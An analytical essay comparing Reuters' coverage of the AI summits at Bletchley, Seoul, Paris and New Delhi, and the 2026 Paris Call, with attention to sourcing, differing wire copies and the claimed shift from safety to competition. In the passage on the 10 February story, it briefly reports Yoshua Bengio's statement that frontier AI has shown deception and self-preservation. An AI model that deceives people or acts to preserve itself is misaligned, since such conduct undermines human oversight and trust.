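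### Motives and missing records

Summit organisers want their event to look important, so the sources for the Paris preview had good reason to mention a large round sum of money and the possibility that the United States and China would both sign. Some may also have hoped that publicity would make it harder for the Americans to refuse. The motives behind the delegation story are harder to guess. A source angry about the cancelled trips would have had a reason to talk, but would have been less likely to offer an innocent explanation for the administration's actions.

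Before a summit, even an honest source can only describe plans. Three weeks before Seoul, where Yoshua Bengio was due to present the scientific report, his spokesperson told Hemmadi that Bengio had not decided whether to attend in person or online. A delegation list is more settled four days before a summit. The result of a negotiation is the hardest to predict, because a single government can change it on the last day, and no source in Paris could speak for the US government.

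These are reasons for caution, but a reader who relied on official documents alone would have been badly informed about attendance. The UK government's programme for the ministers' session in Seoul refers to representatives from 30 countries. The Japanese foreign ministry also gave a figure of about 30, but for the countries invited. The list of participants has only 20 governments, and it omits eight of the countries that the UK government named as signatories of the ministers' statement. The current versions of the list and the programme date from 13 June, three weeks after the session. Coulter's sources gave no number, but in April they correctly described which way attendance was heading.

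The case for the delegation story is even stronger. The Paris statement lists the governments that signed it, but not who travelled with them or whose plans to attend were cancelled. The Commerce Department's June 2025 announcement describes the institute's work under its new name but doesn't mention Paris. If nobody close to the plans had talked to Reuters, the public would probably not have learned that the institute's staff had been due to attend.

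## How Reuters described the move from safety to competition

Between the Bletchley and Paris summits, Reuters reporters judged several times whether governments in general had come to care less about AI safety, mostly in sentences that name no source. They had to rely on their own judgment because no published text or well-placed source could have established this.

| Date | What Reuters wrote | Attributed to |
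|---|---|---|
| 4 November 2023 | A global plan for overseeing AI "remains a long way off" | Nobody |
| 29 April 2024 | Attention has turned from existential risk to the data and electricity that AI needs | Nobody |
| 21 May 2024 | Discussion of regulation has moved from doomsday scenarios to "practical concerns" | Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the AI company Cohere |
| 10 February 2025 | "Eagerness to rein in AI has waned" | Nobody |
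| 11 February 2025 | The mood has shifted from concerns about safety to geopolitical competition | Nobody |

In their November 2023 analysis, whose headline calls global agreement "a distant hope", Coulter and Sandle portray governments that agree on the need to regulate AI but disagree on how to do it and "who will lead such efforts". The analysis does not describe a change of priorities, but it gives the starting point from which later reports measure one.

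In April 2024 Coulter wrote that attention had turned away from existential risk. The closest support in his article is a remark by Francine Bennett, interim director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies data and AI. She said the policy debate had "expanded to include" other concerns, such as market concentration and environmental impacts. This is a weaker claim than Coulter's, because an expanded debate still includes its old subjects.

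A few weeks later, Gomez went further than Bennett, telling Reuters that the discussion had moved on to uses of AI in areas like medicine and finance. His company would be subject to any rules on advanced models, so he had an interest in the change he described. The Hindu's copy names him and his company, so readers can take that interest into account. His remark is also odd in a dispatch that mainly reported promises about severe risks from sixteen companies, including his own.

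The four reports from April 2024 onwards describe four different shifts: towards resources, towards practical uses, away from regulation and towards rivalry between countries. These can happen separately, since a government may lose interest in regulating AI without wanting to compete with other countries to build it.

The reports also differ on when the change took place. Coulter put it before the Seoul summit. But in its preview of the Paris summit, Reuters wrote that safety commitments had dominated the conversation at both Bletchley and Seoul, which puts the change after Seoul.

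### Two versions of the story of 10 February

On the first day of the Paris summit, Reuters sent out a story by Dastin. One version is still on the website of the American radio station WDEZ, and another is on the business news site Zawya. Both contain the sentence about waning eagerness, but they quote almost entirely different people.

| Position | WDEZ copy | Zawya copy |
|---|---|---|
| Speaks for industry, opportunity or lighter rules | Emmanuel Macron; James Manyika of Google; the chief executive of the French AI company Mistral | Emmanuel Macron; Sam Altman of OpenAI |
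| Describes the race without taking a side | Chatham House, a British think tank | Nobody |
| Warns about risks, jobs or weaker protections | Nobody | Brian Chen of the non-profit Data & Society; Yoshua Bengio; Gilbert Houngbo of the International Labour Organization; Christy Hoffman of UNI Global Union |

Macron is hard to place because he warned that having no rules would be dangerous, then warned against having too many. Even if he is counted on both sides, nobody else in the WDEZ copy argues for caution, while four of the six people in the Zawya copy do. Bengio said that frontier AI had already shown a capacity for deception and self-preservation. Chen feared that American pressure would weaken the EU's AI Act. A subheading in the WDEZ copy reads "Competitiveness", and the one in the Zawya copy reads "Risks".

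The Zawya copy is probably the later of the two, because in it the leaders "convened" in Paris, while in the WDEZ copy they "are convening". It also corrects an error in the WDEZ copy, which treats the given name of China's vice-premier, Zhang Guoqing, as his surname. If that order is right, Reuters made the story more balanced during the day but barely changed its opening judgement. Comparing Reuters with another agency using only the WDEZ copy would make Reuters seem far more sympathetic to business than it was by the evening.

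The Zawya copy also lacks a sentence about the US AI Safety Institute. Dastin had written that Trump was not sending the institute to Paris, "in a troubling sign" to people who hoped for global rules based on risk. Four days earlier, Reuters' sources had cautioned against reading much into the institute's absence. The story was better without the sentence, which left out that warning, though Reuters may have cut it only for space.

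### Three copies of the story on Vance

JD Vance spoke on 11 February, the second day of the Paris summit. The sentence about the shifting mood appears near the top of all three client copies compared here, without a source. The copies differ on the two countries that did not sign the Paris statement.

The fullest copy of the Reuters story is *Vance tells Europeans that heavy regulation could kill AI*, by Dastin and Melander, which the Arizona Digital Free Press carried. It reports that the United States and Britain did not sign, "without saying why". The copy in Sint Maarten's Daily Herald, under the same headline, reports that the two countries did not sign but leaves out "without saying why". The Kathmandu Post's copy, *Vance warns Europeans that heavy regulation could kill AI*, does not mention the missing signatures.

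None of the copies has a time on it, so their order has to be inferred from their contents. In the Nepalese copy, delegates "will meet" to see whether they can reconcile their interests, which suggests that it is the earliest. In the Arizona copy, Vance is "likely" to discuss tariffs with Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, and in the Sint Maarten copy he has already met her. The Kathmandu Post may have cut the paragraph on the signatures, but that paragraph is second in the Arizona copy, and newspapers usually cut from the end.

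If the Nepalese copy is the earliest, Reuters wrote that the mood had shifted before it reported the missing signatures. In that case, the missing signatures cannot have been the main reason for the claim, although readers of the later copies would naturally take them as evidence for it. Reuters introduced them more carefully, as a sign of "divergences on AI governance".

### Evidence for the description

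Vance's opening remarks are the best evidence of the move from safety to competition. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), he told the audience that his subject was AI opportunity, not AI safety, which he noted was the name of an earlier summit. He then made four points: American AI would remain the "gold standard" worldwide, excessive regulation could kill the industry, AI must stay free of ideological bias, and the administration would make AI a tool for creating jobs. The Spectator's *Read* highlights his line that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety".

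None of the three copies of the Reuters story quotes either remark about safety. Reuters therefore reported that concern about safety had given way to competition, but not that the American vice-president had said so himself.

The programme of the Paris summit also fits the description. Reuters had reported beforehand that new regulation was not on the agenda. CSIS found a "significant narrative shift", already visible in the change of name from "safety" to "action". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh went further in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by the London defence think tank RUSI, writing that the French organisers had removed risk rather than just given it a lower priority. Participants presented company safety frameworks in hotels around the city and discussed the International AI Safety Report in a back room.

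Ó hÉigeartaigh took part and was disappointed. He thought the summits should have continued the work begun at Bletchley, and he says he was among those who underestimated how fast political priorities were changing. But CSIS also describes safety as a subject for the side events.

European leaders also used the language of competition. DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025), published on the day of Vance's speech, quotes von der Leyen on where Europe could "truly lead the race" and Macron on the need to "resynchronize with the rest of the world" by simplifying rules. Its writer, Mark Scott, judged that the summit had turned "almost exclusively" to competition, much the same conclusion that Reuters reached that day.

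Scott also noted that the final statement still dealt with safety. It calls for AI to be "safe, secure and trustworthy" and praises the two earlier summits, so CSIS overstated the change when it wrote that safety seemed to have disappeared from the official documents. But safety was no longer central, and the statement had no equivalent of Bletchley's warning about catastrophic harm.

Russell Wald, executive director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, is the only expert Dastin and Melander quote on the change. He told Reuters that there had been "an unequivocal shift" in American policy and that safety would no longer be its main focus. His statement is strong evidence about the United States, but Reuters described the mood in general, so it needed the European evidence too.

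### Rivalry before Paris

Reuters had described competition at the summits before 2025. In their November 2023 analysis, Coulter and Sandle cited attendees who said the United States, the EU and China had each "tried to assert their dominance" at Bletchley behind an image of unity. Wu Zhaohui, the Chinese vice-minister, told delegates that all countries had equal rights to develop and use AI, which Reuters interpreted as a sign of tension with the West. Vera Jourova, the European commissioner, said the battle would be lost if democracies became "rule-takers".

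Much of that rivalry was over who would write the rules, whereas in Paris leaders competed openly over who would build and sell the technology. But industry was already a concern at Bletchley, where the French economy minister complained that a single country might hold all the technology.

France was also acting on that concern at the time. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) describes how France joined Germany and Italy in late 2023 in opposing binding rules for general-purpose AI models in the EU's AI Act. The three governments wanted European companies to have a voice in "the global race of AI". Eighteen months earlier, France had itself proposed extending the act to such models. Kraus links the reversal to the rise of Mistral, which a former French minister had co-founded. France signed the Bletchley Declaration at about the time it was turning against regulation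 at home, more than a year before Trump returned to office.

Britain fits the description badly for a different reason. It said it had declined to sign partly because the Paris statement did too little on national security, which suggests it was still concerned about the dangers.

Kraus nevertheless finds a real retreat from safety well beyond the summits. The G7's 2025 statement on AI does not contain the word "safety", although two years earlier the same governments had produced a code of conduct that included tests for biological threats. He gives similar examples from NATO and the Munich Security Conference. He also lists safety work that continued, including joint testing by several national institutes and a first AI dialogue between Britain and China, but considers such work increasingly the exception. On his evidence, Reuters was right about the direction, but "shifted" makes the change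 sound more sudden and complete than it was.

Some of the shift from safety to competition may have been a return to normal, since the Bletchley summit came a year after ChatGPT's launch, when the press was unusually alarmed. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) compared news coverage before and after the launch, using a dictionary of "frames", the situations that particular words call to mind. After the launch, words of warning took up a much larger share of coverage, and vague references to "AI risks" became more common.

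Existential risk did not dominate the wider press either. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) examined news media in 27 countries and found that they wrote mostly about harms to society, followed by legal and rights-related risks, and little about existential risk. Coulter's phrase "from existential risk" therefore describes the Bletchley agenda much better than what most people were reading about AI.

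Neither of those studies measures what governments said. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (Pérez-Urbina, 2025) comes closer because it describes a shift in global debate from safety and ethics to rapid action, but only as background to an analysis of 14 texts that AI executives published between 2017 and 2025. Pérez-Urbina found that excessive trust in technology generally increased in these texts after ChatGPT, and that disagreement sharpened. Governments were moving towards caution in 2023, so the executives' texts are poor evidence of governments' views.

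### The same speech in other agencies' reports

The Associated Press and the French agency AFP gave Vance's speech as much prominence as Reuters did, but neither presented it as part of a change since Bletchley.

In the AP article *JD Vance says AI is ‘on par with the invention…’*, Adamson and Madhani (2025) described a "three-way rift" in which America left AI to the market, Europe regulated it and China backed its companies with state money. They called the Trump administration the "glaring outlier" for not signing the Paris statement. Unlike Reuters, they did not mention that Britain had not signed either, which makes the United States look more isolated than it was.

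AFP's *JD Vance puts Europe, China on notice at AI summit* (2025) contrasts Vance with the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, who minutes earlier had called for global standards to address risks. It ends with Max Tegmark, head of the Future of Life Institute, complaining that a leaked draft of the statement did not mention threats to humanity's survival.

AP and AFP both gave the dangers more room than Reuters did in its story on the speech. AP wrote that concerns about them had "loomed over the summit" and quoted a NATO admiral who feared that people would "lose control of everything". All three agencies were covering the same event, so the mood Reuters described depended partly on which speakers its reporters chose to quote. AP and AFP showed governments at odds, but only Reuters told readers that the tone had changed since 2023, which was useful context despite some simplification.

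### How the description has aged

Some parts of Coulter's April 2024 article have held up better than others. He wrote that hype about AI's potential was giving way to questions about its limitations. He quoted Jack Stilgoe of University College London, who called the technology's failure to live up to the hype "inevitable". Investors had some doubts that month, and Meta's shares had just fallen 13% after it announced more spending on AI.

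This was a poor guide to what was coming. By early 2025, Ó hÉigeartaigh could point to "astonishing performances" within three months on tests of mathematics, coding and visual reasoning that were designed to be difficult. AI has advanced much further since. Stilgoe also said that the future need not look the way Elon Musk or Sam Altman imagined it, which is still reasonable.

But Coulter was right about electricity and data centres. Before the Paris summit, France and the United Arab Emirates agreed on a data-centre project worth up to $50 billion. A year later, Vengattil (2026) reported in *From OpenAI to Google, India hosts global AI summit* that Google, Microsoft and Amazon had committed a combined $68 billion to AI and cloud infrastructure in India.

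In that report, published as the New Delhi summit opened in February 2026, Vengattil also wrote, without giving a source, that the summits at Bletchley, Seoul and Paris "were dominated by safety commitments, voluntary corporate pledges and governance declarations". A year earlier, Reuters had described Paris as different from the previous summits. The list is defensible because the Paris statement was a governance declaration, but someone who read only this report would conclude that the turn away from safety began in India.

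The wording closely resembles the sentence in the 2025 preview about safety commitments dominating "prior global AI summits". Reporters often reuse background paragraphs, and someone may have added Paris to an old one without checking whether it belonged there. Reuters had now placed the change before Seoul, after Seoul and, by implication, after Paris, so each new summit looked like a departure from the ones before it.

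Other accounts of New Delhi were more consistent with what Reuters had written in 2025. Axios (2026) wrote that a shift towards business that began the year before was continuing. Brookings (2026), a Washington think tank, wrote that the spread and adoption of AI had replaced safety as the organising idea. Anda Bologa of CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, described a gradual change across all four summits and pointed out that the Delhi declaration uses neither "risk" nor "safety".

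Counting words can mislead here because some of the change is in vocabulary. The governments' declaration called "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" the foundation of public trust, AFP (2026) reported, and Britain had already replaced "safety" with "security" in the name of its institute. But AFP also found no concrete commitments in the text, which may help explain why the United States signed it. The head of the American delegation had said the day before, "We totally reject global governance of AI", according to Aletihad (2026).

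Safety remained a topic in New Delhi. Leading AI companies endorsed voluntary commitments there, which Fortune (2026) described as safety commitments. The German broadcaster DW, using material from Reuters and two other agencies, led its report on the leaders' speeches with Modi's and Macron's calls for safety (Kapoor, 2026, *India AI summit*).

The event that fits least well with the idea of a one-way shift from safety to competition took place in November 2026, again in Paris. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) commits its signatories to building advanced AI that is "safe, secure, useful, and widely available to all". Macron, whose 2025 summit had sidelined safety, now wanted independent public assessments of advanced models, faster alerts about serious incidents and accountability for developers, according to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities*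 (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral were among the companies that signed.

This was only a partial return to Bletchley. The United States and China did not sign, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that the text lacked teeth. The signatories also present safety as a means to an end. In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), as published on the Dutch government's website, Government.nl, they say their ambition is to lay the foundations for "safe adoption".

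Less than four weeks later, Macron was urging Europe to invest faster in AI to keep up with the United States and China (Euronews, *Macron urges Europe to accelerate AI investment*, 2026). He evidently saw no contradiction. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a Georgetown University researcher who attended the 2025 summit, had told The Cipher Brief that risks were "pushed off to the side" there but that safety and competition could coexist. *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* (Campos and Touzet, 2025) had offered a precedent in a 1955 Geneva conference on the civilian uses of nuclear technology, which helped draw attention to nuclear safety. Reuters' sentence of February 2025 fairly described which subject leaders preferred to talk about that week, but it was a poor basis for predicting that they would stop talking about safety.
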